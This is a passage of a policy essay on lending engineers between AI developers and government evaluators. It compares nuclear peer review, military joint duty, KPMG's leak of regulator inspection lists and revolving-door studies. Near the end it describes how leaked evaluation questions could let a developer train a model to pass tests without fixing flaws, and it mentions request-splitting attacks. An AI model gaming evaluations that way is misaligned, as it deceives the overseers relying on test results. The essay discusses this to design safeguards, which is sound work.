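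INPO's own report was confidential, but someone leaked it to the New York Times. In it, INPO blamed a preference for production over safety and warned that other companies might share the problem (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). The diagnosis was candid but late, because INPO's teams had been reviewing the plant while the cavity grew.

The resident's mistake seems to have come more from a lack of specialist knowledge than from friendship with the plant's managers. Congress had worried about both dangers in 1980, and the NRC had replied that specialists from regional offices would support the residents. High turnover probably made the problem worse, because the plant refuelled only every two years and inspectors can examine the lid closely only when the reactor is shut down. An inspector who stayed for 2.7 years would see it once or twice, too rarely to notice that the deposits were growing.

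Peer reviewers have a different weakness. They know how plants work far better than most outsiders, but they learned it in the same industry. If staff at many plants consider a little boric acid normal, an engineer on loan from one of those plants may too. Engineers on loan from AI developers could similarly overlook a risky training practice that every developer uses.

### Did loans bring safety and production closer?

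INPO at least borrowed the right people. An operations manager who had spent two years reviewing other plants, and had seen what happened at those that took too many risks, could return to a job deciding whether to keep a reactor running. Rees found that ideas of professional duty had spread through the industry, and the later rise in both output and reliability fits his account.

There is much less evidence about what happened inside individual companies. No published study seems to compare plants that took back many loaned employees with plants that took back few, or to examine whether safety objections were taken more seriously after those employees returned. The known failures are discouraging. In the mid-1990s, more than 15 years after INPO's founding, the NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from the Millstone plant in Connecticut, and employees there complained of harassment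 for raising safety concerns. In 2002, managers at Davis-Besse still put production ahead of safety. According to an NRC history, the agency monitored the safety culture at the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, until 2009 and reviewed 20 outside assessments before it was satisfied.

### What AI developers lack

AI developers are much less exposed to each other's failures than nuclear operators are. Bad publicity does spread from one developer to others, as the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face showed. But Anthropic doesn't have to pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes, and developers have no mutual insurer that charges higher premiums to members with poor safety reviews. A serious accident at one company might even send customers to another.

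Competition also makes the loans riskier. When utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could show a plant in Georgia how to reduce its shutdowns without losing her employer any customers. INPO survived when many states later opened electricity to competition. But electricity is the same product whoever generates it, while AI companies compete through the training methods an evaluator would need to see. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted a similar obstacle, because oil companies guard their technology from one another.

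Nuclear engineers also have much more settled standards than AI engineers. A visiting operator can recognise a badly maintained valve because thousands of people have operated similar valves for decades. AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is scheming, so an AI engineer on loan would bring useful experience but fewer agreed rules for judging another company's work.

Nuclear plants have predictable quiet periods when they can spare staff. Members of the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, lend one another staff for refuelling and repairs, separately from INPO's reviews. The borrowing plant repays the cost. The Utilities Service Alliance (2019) counted 4,382 loaned days in 2015 at an average of $42 an hour, or about $1.8 million at ten hours a day. With coordination help from the alliance's staff, plants agreed to exchange 77 employees for the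 2019 refuelling seasons. The lender saves money because it releases people when it has little for them to do. A frontier AI developer may never have such quiet periods if it begins preparing its next model before it has launched the last one.

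## Joint duty in the US military: rotation as a condition of promotion

Nuclear utilities lend engineers to INPO by choice, but an AI developer that never has a quiet period might never choose to. The US military's services were similarly reluctant to share their best officers, so Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Since then, officers have normally had to serve in a "joint" post, working with people from other services, before becoming generals or admirals. By 2001 there were 9,146 such posts, making the system far larger than any of the loan schemes for AI, cyber or nuclear staff.

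### Rivalry between the services

GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) explains that before 1986 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each trained and promoted their own officers and kept the most talented for their own important posts. While an officer served on a joint staff, competitors for promotion were gaining experience commanding ships or battalions. A capability engineer considering a year with a government evaluator has much the same worry about falling behind colleagues.

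The separation mattered most when the services had to fight together. In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran combined Navy helicopters, Marine pilots, Air Force transport planes and Army commandos. Commanders called off the mission because too many helicopters broke down. A helicopter then hit a transport plane on the ground, killing eight men. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, some Army units couldn't reach Navy ships by radio.

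### What the Act required

The Defense Secretary had to publish a list of joint posts for majors, Navy lieutenant commanders and more senior officers. These posts were supposed to give officers experience of using land, sea and air forces together, and a post inside an officer's own service couldn't count. To become a one-star general or admiral, an officer had to complete a full tour in a listed post or get a waiver.

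The Act also required joint education, which the Defense Department divided into two phases. Officers take the first at one of their service's colleges, over a full academic year or part-time. The second brings officers from different services together at the Joint Forces Staff College in Virginia. When GAO reviewed this phase, the law required it to last at least three months. Some officers take both phases at once at a college in Washington. Officers who had both the education and the joint experience could become "joint specialty officers", a category Congress created for the most important joint posts.

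Congress expected the services to send weak officers to joint posts or neglect those who went, so it set promotion targets. Officers on the Joint Staff, who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were to be promoted at least as often as colleagues at their own service's headquarters, where the services traditionally put strong candidates. The same target applied to joint specialty officers. Officers in other joint posts were to be promoted at no less than their service's average rate. The targets applied to groups, so no individual officer was guaranteed promotion.

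Congress has shortened the minimum tour twice, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10*.

| Year of law | Minimum for generals and admirals | Minimum for other officers |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3 years | 3½ years |
| 1988 | 2 years | 3 years |
| 2016 | 2 years | 2 years |

From the start, officers with scarce combat skills could leave joint duty after two years. The Navy now gives full credit after 22 months and a day, according to MyNavyHR. The Defense Secretary can also let officers combine temporary duty, training and exercises to equal a full tour.

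The services had practical reasons for wanting shorter tours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force implements changes to joint matters joint tour credit* says most Air Force officers who left before 36 months used to need a waiver from the Defense Secretary, and the service had to delay moves that would have helped their careers. The standard Air Force posting remained 36 months after the 2016 change, and the Air Reserve Personnel Center's *AF implements changes to joint matters joint tour credit* says the service expected most officers to complete it.

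Congress made the education rule stricter over the same period. In 2001 it decided that most new generals and admirals would eventually need the joint specialty as well as a joint tour. It postponed the start of this requirement by a year, to autumn 2008, and then replaced the specialty with the designation "joint qualified officer", which officers still need for promotion to one-star rank.

### Waivers

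The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for consideration for promotion* lets the Defense Secretary waive the requirement on five grounds. Four cover doctors, chaplains and lawyers; scientific and technical specialists; some officers already serving in joint posts; and a few whose joint service began before 1987. The fifth is "the good of the service". Each waiver must be for a named individual. An officer promoted for the good of the service must take a joint post as their first job at the new rank, which is sensible because the waiver then only postpones joint service.

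In fiscal 1995, nine years after the Act, 49% of new generals and admirals still needed a waiver. The share fell to 20% in 1999 and rose to about a quarter in 2001. The department told GAO that the 2001 figure was misleading without a breakdown by type of waiver, but it couldn't provide one. The department's objection was reasonable. About 31 of the 124 officers promoted that year had waivers, and at most seven of those were for the good of the service. The rest presumably included many doctors and lawyers for whom a joint tour would have made little sense.

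Between 1995 and 2000, the Marine Corps used the discretionary waiver for 19% of its promotions to one-star rank, the Army for 17% and the Navy for 13%, while the Air Force used it once. In 2000 the Defense Secretary capped its use at 10% of promotions a year.

The Navy also obtained a temporary exemption for officers qualified to run nuclear reactors. Until 1997 they could become one-star admirals without a joint tour, though they needed one before their second star. AI developers would probably ask for a similar exemption for the engineers who carry out their largest training runs. Those engineers are just as hard to replace, and they are the people a rotation scheme most needs to include.

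### Posts that were joint mainly on paper

A service can also comply with less effort by changing what counts as a joint post. The department considered lists ranging from 6,000 to more than 11,000 posts and published one of about 8,000 in April 1987. The list included every sufficiently senior post at organisations such as the Joint Staff and the regional commands. Other defence agencies could list up to half of theirs, according to a study for the Joint Staff by RAND, a research organisation. Managers at those agencies chose which posts to list.

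GAO interviewed people in a random sample of posts on the joint duty list and reported the results to Congress in *DOD's Implementation of Joint Officer Personnel Policies* (Rodrigues, 1989). It found that 39% of the posts in the commands and central staffs (95 of 241) and 58% of those in the other defence agencies (77 of 133) gave no joint operational experience. In a sample of agency posts that managers had left off the list, 28% did provide such experience.

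Some posts inside a single service were more joint than those on the list. One Army intelligence officer in Korea held three jobs at once, including one on the American and South Korean combined staff, where he had his office. GAO interviewed 27 officers who held two or three jobs in this way and judged that 19 were getting joint operational experience. Such a post could count as joint duty only if the service transferred it on paper to a joint organisation, which the services were reluctant to do.

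Most of the posts that failed GAO's test involved joint planning, policy or technical work, and only about 2% of those in the sample from the commands and central staffs served a single service, so these figures don't mean that four officers in ten were avoiding other services. Working on supplies every day with someone from the Navy might change an Army officer's attitude as much as planning a battle. But the Act was meant to give officers experience of using forces together, and many posts didn't offer it. Rodrigues thought it better to grant more waivers than to count unsuitable posts. This seems right for AI too, because a waiver shows that someone hasn't served with an evaluator, whereas if unsuitable posts counted, a year in a developer's government relations office could appear in the figures as evaluator experience.

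### Did service loyalties weaken?

The promotion figures are the best evidence that joint duty became less harmful to careers. GAO grouped promotions by service, rank and year, and counted how many groups met the target.

| Officers | Groups meeting the target, 1988–94 | Groups meeting the target, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff | 43 of 68 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Joint specialty officers | 26 of 52 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
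| Other joint posts | 41 of 82 (50%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

Officers with average prospects would beat the average in roughly half of such comparisons, so the early result for other joint posts is about what one would expect if joint duty neither helped nor hurt. By the later period, officers in those posts seem to have had somewhat better prospects, either because promotion boards valued joint duty more or because the services were sending better officers. Rodrigues had already reported in 1989, using data from the first nine months of 1988, that officers in joint posts were generally at least as good as their service's average, judged by signs such as early promotion and selection for command.

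The improvement didn't reach everyone. For officers in other joint posts seeking promotion to colonel or Navy captain, the Air Force met the target in 10 of the 14 years to 2001, the Marine Corps in six, the Army in two and the Navy in none. If the Navy had had an even chance of meeting the target each year, the probability of missing it all 14 times would have been about one in 16,000, so its officers in these posts were clearly at a disadvantage. This may be partly because the Navy expects its officers to spend long periods at sea.

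A promotion target can also lead an agency to limit how many people it covers. The department was selective in naming joint specialty officers because the law required them, as a group, to be promoted at least as often as headquarters staff. Their number fell by 56% between 1990 and 1997, from just over 12,000, and by 2002 about 2,700 officers had the qualifications but not the title. Partly as a result, the department couldn't fill the jobs that most needed them. In 2001 joint specialty officers held only 331 of 808 "critical" joint posts. Other officers held 311, and the rest were vacant.

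Joint education had similar trouble. The military sent about 3,000 officers a year to joint posts but had only about 1,200 places in its second phase of joint education, and 154 of the places at the Joint Forces Staff College went unused in 2001. The Navy filled 67% of its share there and the Air Force 98%. Places went unused partly because an officer's own service paid if she attended on her way to a joint post, while the joint organisation paid if she went later, so each had a reason to leave the cost to the other. Commands also didn't want to lose an officer for three months.

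GAO surveyed 557 officers in joint posts and held discussions with 513. About 70% of those surveyed thought joint duty had helped their careers at least moderately, but only 51% overall and 29% of Marines called it a clearly defined part of their career path. Officers from every service named time away from their own service as the greatest drawback. Many avoided the joint specialty because they feared it would bring one joint posting after another.

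GAO concluded in 2002 that "service parochialisms still prevail". Its evidence was mostly indirect, such as differences in how many education places each service filled. The survey wasn't a random sample, included nobody who had avoided joint duty, and couldn't compare officers' attitudes with those before 1986. The figures show that officers increasingly took joint posts and that doing so did less harm to most of their careers, but not how much it reduced their tendency to favour their own service.

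RAND's *Framing a Strategic Approach for Joint Officer Management* cites successful operations in Iraq, Bosnia and Afghanistan as evidence that the services now fight well together. It's hard to say how much of that success came from rotation. The Act probably helped, but it also gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the regional commanders more authority. Better communications and years of operating together would have made a difference too.

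### Box-ticking

Critics have complained that officers could satisfy the rule without anyone making much use of what they learned. Carpenter (2011), in *The Joint Officer Professional Specialist*, argued that the department was losing valuable expertise because it had no career paths for joint officers. Some senior officers told GAO that they didn't check whether their staff had completed the second phase of joint education and didn't mind if they hadn't. According to Federal News Network, another RAND study years later still recommended that the department specify what graduates of joint education should be able to do.

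Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon creates ‘Joint Warfighting Evaluation’ for general and admiral promotions* that people can treat the requirements as a "box checking" exercise. She was commenting on a new test for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for a first star. They will have to work through a military problem, in some versions against an opponent controlled by AI. The first assessments are due between February and June 2027, and the Pentagon hasn't decided how much they will count, according to Army Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026). The test will supplement existing promotion processes. Its designers seem to accept that a record of past posts is not enough to identify good commanders.

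An AI developer could use the same idea and ask a returning engineer to find the flaws in a set of training tasks before giving her credit for a secondment. That would be harder to fake than a year on a CV, and it could be fairer to people who can't get a place. Hendrick Simoes, a retired sailor with long experience of ranking boards, pointed out in Task & Purpose's *Hegseth directs ‘joint warfighting ability’ be considered for officer, NCO promotions* (2026) that some military careers offer far fewer joint posts than others.

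### The intelligence agencies' civilian programme

Congress extended the idea to civilian intelligence staff after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators criticised the agencies for failing to share information. The intelligence reform law of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to encourage rotation between agencies and to make service in more than one of them a condition of promotion to posts the Director would specify. The law named Goldwater-Nichols as the model.

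The resulting civilian joint duty programme normally required a rotation, usually of one to three years, for promotion to senior ranks. A CIA analyst might spend a year at the FBI and then return. This is closer to a secondment than military joint duty is, because she keeps her CIA job throughout.

The programme was harder to set up because the agencies belong to several departments, and each department manages its own staff. The Director had to get the departments' agreement, and the detailed rules came only in 2007. Still, all the agencies belonged to one government and their staff already held clearances, advantages that a scheme for AI developers would lack.

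### Why the rule could bind

Goldwater-Nichols worked as well as it did because the government controlled both the joint posts and the promotions. Congress could define the ranks, require the Defense Department to list the joint posts, and deny promotion to general or admiral to anyone who hadn't served in one. An officer who disliked the rule couldn't reach that rank by moving to another employer.

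An engineer at OpenAI can move to a competitor that doesn't require a secondment. Her employer decides what counts as a promotion, and it can give her a larger team and more computing power without changing her title. Governments don't control any of this. They could try to influence promotions indirectly in three ways, all weaker than military law.

A licence condition would be the closest substitute. A government could refuse permission to train the largest models unless, say, a quarter of the people who approve training runs had spent a year with an evaluator. But neither the British nor the US government requires such a licence, so a legislature would have to create one first. The condition would also have to define approvers by the work they do rather than by job title, or a developer could give a former secondee formal approval powers while someone else made the decisions. A regulator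 would probably hesitate to halt a company's work for reaching 18% instead of 25%, so fines would be a more believable threat.

The government could ask for rotation in its contracts for AI services, which would need less new law. Whether a developer agreed would depend on how much it wanted the contract. If each secondee cost her employer $1 million a year in pay and shares, sending 143 people would cost $143 million a year. OpenAI's 2025 defence contract was worth up to $200 million in total. A developer may reject terms even from a very large customer, as Anthropic did when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A contract term also wouldn't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

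A voluntary pledge could start fastest. Developers could promise to send capability staff, hold their posts open and publish how many went, returned and were later promoted. Outsiders could then see whether only safety researchers were going. But a company can abandon a pledge when a launch is late, or interpret it narrowly, as critics say OpenAI did with Sam Altman's promise on embedded evaluators. Voluntary talent exchanges in defence and intelligence have also attracted few people, even when backed by law.

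### How many people would have to go

The following illustration uses assumed numbers. A developer has 2,000 technical staff and sends 20 a year to a government evaluator for one year each. Of these, 70% return, so 14 come back each year. Every year, 20% of the returners still at the company leave it. The number with evaluator experience stops growing when departures equal arrivals:

people with experience = (number sent each year × share who return) ÷ share of returners who leave each year

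= (20 × 0.70) ÷ 0.20 = 70

That is 3.5% of the technical staff. Reaching that level also takes time, with about 47 people after five years of returns and 62 after ten. If the company doubled in size meanwhile, the share would be less than 2%.

| Sent each year | Share who return | Returners leaving each year | People with experience | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 20% | 70 | 3.5% |
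| 20 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 9% |
| 56 | 90% | 10% | about 500 | 25% |
| 143 | 70% | 20% | about 500 | 25% |

If the developer kept more people after they returned, it could reach 25% by sending 56 people a year instead of 143. Without better retention, the 143 secondees from this one company would outnumber the roughly 100 staff that the New York Times reported at UK AISI in May 2026. The institute couldn't supervise them all properly, and it would hardly be independent of a company that supplied most of the people working there.

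A rule for leaders alone, like the one for generals, would require sending fewer people, but many would still have to qualify for each post because nobody knows years ahead who will deserve promotion. In 2001, the military promoted 124 officers to one-star rank and was sending about 3,000 a year to joint posts, or about 24 for every new general or admiral, although it needed many of them there anyway. Suppose the developer fills ten leading capability posts a year and wants three qualified candidates for each. To get 30 people back each year, it has to send at least 43. Four developers of the same size would send at least 172.

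## Audit, tax and patents: leaks and favours when staff change sides

If four developers sent 172 people a year to a government evaluator and 70% went back, about 120 engineers would return each year knowing something about how the evaluator tests models. A scandal in American auditing shows what a company can do with such knowledge. A dispute over British tax law is harder to judge, because staff on loan to the government took their expertise back to their employers, apparently without breaking any rule.

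### How KPMG learned which audits its regulator would inspect

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of the audits that accountancy firms carry out on listed American companies. It chooses the sample in secret and tells each firm only later. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American financial markets, describes how KPMG got hold of these choices. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

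The PCAOB found faults in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files onto a personal hard drive. Over lunch on his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, told him the next day to be loyal only to KPMG and to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

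| When | Who leaked | What KPMG staff received | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2015 | Sweet, from his own copies | The list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the topics inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits | Prepared audit teams for inspectors' questions, and gave the criteria to a consultant who was trying to predict the 2016 list |
| May and June 2015 | Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader who was hoping to join KPMG | An internal document on KPMG's audits and news of a cancelled inspection | Prepared for a meeting with the PCAOB |
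| March 2016 | Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader | The names of 13 clients | Reviewed and revised the files on seven banks |
| January and February 2017 | Wada | A preliminary list, then a final one of 47 audits | Warned some partners and gave two audits extra staff |

The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files on almost all the audits it named. The timing was much better in 2016, when Wada, angry that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, telephoned Holder, who had joined KPMG the previous summer. He called within the 45 days that auditors then had to assemble their final files after signing a report. To hide what they were doing, a partner told colleagues that the review covered all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

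In that year's inspections, the PCAOB did not criticise KPMG's work on banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness, and picked out two of the reviewed audits as examples of good quality. After the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found faults in the loan-loss work on six.

If the chance of a fault had also been 60% at each of the seven banks, the probability of finding none would have been 0.4⁷, or about one in 600. Ten replacements are a small sample, and the monitoring programme may have legitimately improved some of the seven audits. Still, the leak is by far the most likely reason for most of the difference.

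KPMG's own staff discovered the scheme. In February 2017 Sweet warned a partner about a coming inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. Until then the regulator had little reason to look for a leak, because KPMG's inspection results were good.

### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty covered both the leak and widespread cheating on the firm's training exams. Compliance Week reported that the SEC later barred two former partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt, indefinitely from practising before it as accountants.

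In the criminal case, by contrast, a jury in March 2019 acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

Their appeals depended on whether a list of planned inspections is property. The trial judge thought it was, because the PCAOB spent time and money making the lists. But in December 2022 an appeals court decided in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property under the fraud law. Prosecutors then conceded that the PCAOB's lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". They gave this reasoning in July 2023 in the US Court of Appeals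 for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*.

The court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December 2023 (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023). Wada's lawyer said his client had "committed no crime" (Rollins, *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*, 2023). In February 2024 a federal judge also threw out guilty pleas in the affair (Jarvis, *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*, 2024). These rulings did not change what KPMG had admitted to the SEC.

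### If a developer knew the tests

An AI evaluator's unpublished questions are the closest equivalent to the PCAOB's list and its focus topics. Both bodies examine a sample and use it to judge the rest. A company that knows the sample can fix only that part. KPMG's staff revised seven files in this way. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer similar ones from the public.

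A list of inspections is worthless after a year, but the criteria for selecting them could help the consultant predict later lists. Similarly, an engineer who has forgotten every test question may remember which kinds of attack the evaluator's testers try and which they never get round to. Results about one company can also be useful to another. In April 2016 Sweet gave a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on a rival firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help the partner win another Spanish bank as a client.

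Unlike KPMG, which had no legitimate use for the inspection list, a developer should want to know how testers defeat its safeguards. A returning engineer might tell her team that the model gives dangerous help when users split a request into harmless-looking pieces, which would help the team fix the weakness. But if she hands over the 200 requests that the evaluator uses to measure that weakness, the team can hide it without fixing it. A secondment agreement would have to let staff share the general lesson but not the test requests, and some cases would fall in between.

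A leaked AI test could also do damage for longer than a leaked inspection list. The PCAOB draws up a new list each year, but evaluators like to reuse questions to compare this year's models with last year's. The leak would also be harder to prove. Sweet copied files and his colleagues emailed lists, but an engineer could remember a dozen good questions and write new training tasks around them.

### The patent box and KPMG's secondee

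The British tax dispute, which involved no stolen documents, was about Jonathan Bridges, an employee of KPMG in Britain. He spent a year on loan to the Treasury, where he worked on tax and innovation, among other subjects (Tax Journal). That work included the patent box, which taxes profits from patents at a lower rate. He then went back to KPMG and joined a team that advised companies on the patent box.

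In January 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned the heads of tax at the big four accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, said that Bridges had been the "lead policy adviser" and had then helped clients use the law for a purpose Parliament never intended. Jane McCormick of KPMG replied that secondees don't set legislation, and that the patent box was attracting business to Britain as intended, according to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*.

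The committee's report that April complained that people who had advised the government on tax laws went back to their firms and told clients how to use those laws to pay less tax. Hodge said, "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching." She wanted a code of conduct to ban the practice, according to the UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013). The committee's main evidence of how a firm used the knowledge was a set of KPMG brochures that presented the patent box as a business opportunity to reduce UK tax (New Statesman, 2013).

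The brochures show that KPMG sold advice on rules its secondee had helped to develop. They don't show that he disclosed a secret or shaped the rules to suit clients. Selling advice on a tax break is not improper in itself, since companies are meant to use it. Bridges denied looking for loopholes, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*. The committee wrote only of "what look like cases" of poachers returning to poaching. Its stronger point was that secondments could make the big four seem able to influence laws to help their larger clients at the expense of smaller British businesses. The firms conceded that secondments might give that impression.

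The Treasury called it "totally absurd" to suggest that government shouldn't work with business. Jim Harra of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, said that there were very few secondees and that senior officials closely directed their work. He didn't object to the advice they gave later, so long as it followed Parliament's intentions. Deloitte's head of tax policy said that its secondees had never driven a policy (Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*). David Gauke, the minister responsible, also dismissed the committee's warning as absurd (The Independent's *Tax avoidance*).

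Figures released in 2015 support the claim that numbers were small. From 2012 to 2014 the big four lent eight people to the Treasury's senior policy advisers, three each from Deloitte and PwC and one each from KPMG and Ernst & Young. Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) treated this as evidence against undue influence, as did Accountancy Age's *Treasury reveals level of Big Four secondments* (2015), which put the loans at one to two years each. But headcount is a poor guide to influence, because a single secondee can matter a great deal if he understands a complicated measure better than the officials who direct him.

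Officials did depend on outside expertise. HMRC had 65 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of a multinational charge each other, while the four firms had about 250. It planned to increase its number to 80, which would still have left it outnumbered by about three to one. AI evaluators are in a similar position, and they too would find it hard to tell a secondee's sound technical advice from advice that suits her employer.

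### British rules on secondees since 2013

In June 2013 the UK Government rejected the proposed code of conduct and relied instead on an agreement between the secondee, the Treasury and the secondee's employer. The secondee promises to keep official information confidential and to tell managers at once about any conflict of interest. A breach can lead to disciplinary action and, in some circumstances, to civil or criminal proceedings. These terms deal well enough with a leak of next year's budget, but they don't address the expertise that worried the committee.

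Later rules have filled some of the gaps. Under government procurement guidance updated in 2021, secondees may have to stay out of dealings with their former employers for a time, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains. The UK Government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) also covers secondees.

Waiting periods and lobbying bans can apply to departing officials, but whether they apply to secondees is less clear. The UK Government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, lists permanent staff, staff on fixed-term contracts, special advisers and civil servants on loan to other organisations, but doesn't mention people on loan to the government. A department can fill this gap through the secondment agreement. The Welsh Government (2026) tells managers to supply any conditions on later jobs and conflicts of interest that the agreement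 must include. It normally limits loans to two years.

Even when the rules apply, they often let people take the job and restrict how they use information. Mike Williams, the Treasury's former director of business and international tax, joined a tax review committee in Guernsey in September 2025. HM Treasury's *Business appointment rules return September 2025* (2025) records that he may not draw on privileged information or use his official contacts for private gain. That condition is reasonable, but it is hard to check whether he keeps to it.

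The public often can't find out who is on secondment. Havenhand and Hawley (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*, studied six departments, including the one that then housed UK AISI, and found that none routinely published details of secondments. Between January 2020 and October 2024, the Treasury had 16 secondees from industry, one from a university and none from charities. The Treasury and two other departments refused to release some key information. If a developer lent an engineer to UK AISI on similar terms, rival developers might not know she was there.

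### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

Favours to a future employer are harder to detect than leaks, because an official can do them without disclosing anything confidential. Two American studies looked for such favours in the records of officials who later moved to private firms, and reached different conclusions.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), studied patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked roughly a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later jobs. They could then test whether an examiner was more generous to the firm that eventually hired her than to other firms, and whether her colleagues treated that firm's applications the same way. The comparison with colleagues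 was needed because a firm with unusually good applications would get more patents from every examiner.

Patent examiners' grant rate was more than a tenth higher for applications from their future employers. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where they might have hoped to work, which makes it less likely that examiners simply took jobs with firms whose work they had come to admire. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them less often.

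In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough each outcome was by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They then compared cases by whether their lawyers later left for private law firms.

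On the whole, the lawyers who later left had pursued their cases more aggressively, which suggests they were building a reputation rather than doing favours. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of the opposite. The sample is also far smaller than the patent study's. Talented lawyers may both win more cases and get more job offers, so a lawyer could have gone a little easy on a possible employer and still have looked tougher than the average colleague.

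The results fit together given what each employer could see and what it wanted. SEC cases are public, and firms that defend companies want to hire lawyers who have beaten such companies in court, so an SEC lawyer gains by being tough. A patent examiner makes many decisions that few outsiders notice, but the firm that filed an application notices the result. An approval pleases the firm and its client, and nobody on the other side is there to object, while a rejection does little to advertise the examiner's talent. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators' staff left more often during strict enforcement, which fits the SEC pattern better.

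Testing AI models has features of both jobs. A red team that publishes how it defeated a famous model's safeguards, as UK AISI's has, earns a reputation that any developer would value. But when a tester decides whether to spend another week trying to get more out of a model, only her colleagues and perhaps the developer will know. Evaluators could reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer by publishing more findings under the testers' names and having a second person decide when a test has gone far enough.

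### What each safeguard would have stopped

| Safeguard | KPMG leaks | Tax secondees | Patent examiners | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year cooling-off period | Would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless, but not the lists that Wada supplied in 2017 | Would have prevented an ordinary secondment, unless it covered only patent-box work | Would have delayed the reward for a favour | High, especially for people on short contracts |
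| Recusal | Didn't stop Wada, who was already working on another firm | Could have kept Bridges away from patent-box clients for a time | Would usually have started too late | Low for generalists, high for people with one specialism |
| Need-to-know access | Would probably have stopped Wada, but not Sweet | Little effect, because he needed to know the policy | None | Low |
| Changing tests after departures | Would have defeated Sweet's copied list, but not Wada's | None | None | Almost none, though it takes staff time |
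| Criminal penalties | Punished nobody in the end | None, because there was no apparent crime | Little, because intent is hard to prove | Moderate if the offence is vague |

A cooling-off period would have helped against the 2016 leak. If Sweet and Holder had each had to wait a year, as senior bank examiners must before joining a bank they oversaw, neither would have been at KPMG in March 2016, and Wada would have had no friend there to call. But both could have joined before the 2017 leaks, and a wait doesn't bind someone who stays at the regulator and passes on information from there.

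The burden falls on the people an AI evaluator wants to hire. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2024) cites research showing that outsiders who take senior civil service posts tend to look for a way back after four or five years. An engineer on a 24-month contract will be looking much sooner. If she has seen rival developers' sensitive information, the Business Appointment Rules already require her to apply for permission to join a developer within a year of leaving.

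The government can pay people during the waiting period, which would make the rule easier to accept. If 20 people left UK AISI each year on its top salary of £145,000, and each waited six months on full pay, the cost would be £1.45 million, or about 2% of the institute's £66 million budget. Pay wouldn't make up for half a year away from the field, though. For secondees, it makes more sense to restrict particular tasks than to stop them returning to their employer.

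Recusing someone from a case must include removing their access to the files. The PCAOB had moved Wada to another firm's inspections, yet he still obtained the list for KPMG. An evaluator should take a tester off a developer's case and remove their access to its files as soon as the tester starts talking to that developer about a job. Holder was sending documents to Sweet while Sweet was pressing KPMG to hire her.

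UK AISI's named access lists are therefore a better model, and they do little harm to recruitment. They do lower the quality of the work, because colleagues who can't see a test can't point out its flaws. They also can't stop somebody like Sweet, who needed the inspection list for his job. To stop him, the PCAOB would have needed software that blocked copying to personal drives, or a new inspection list after he left.

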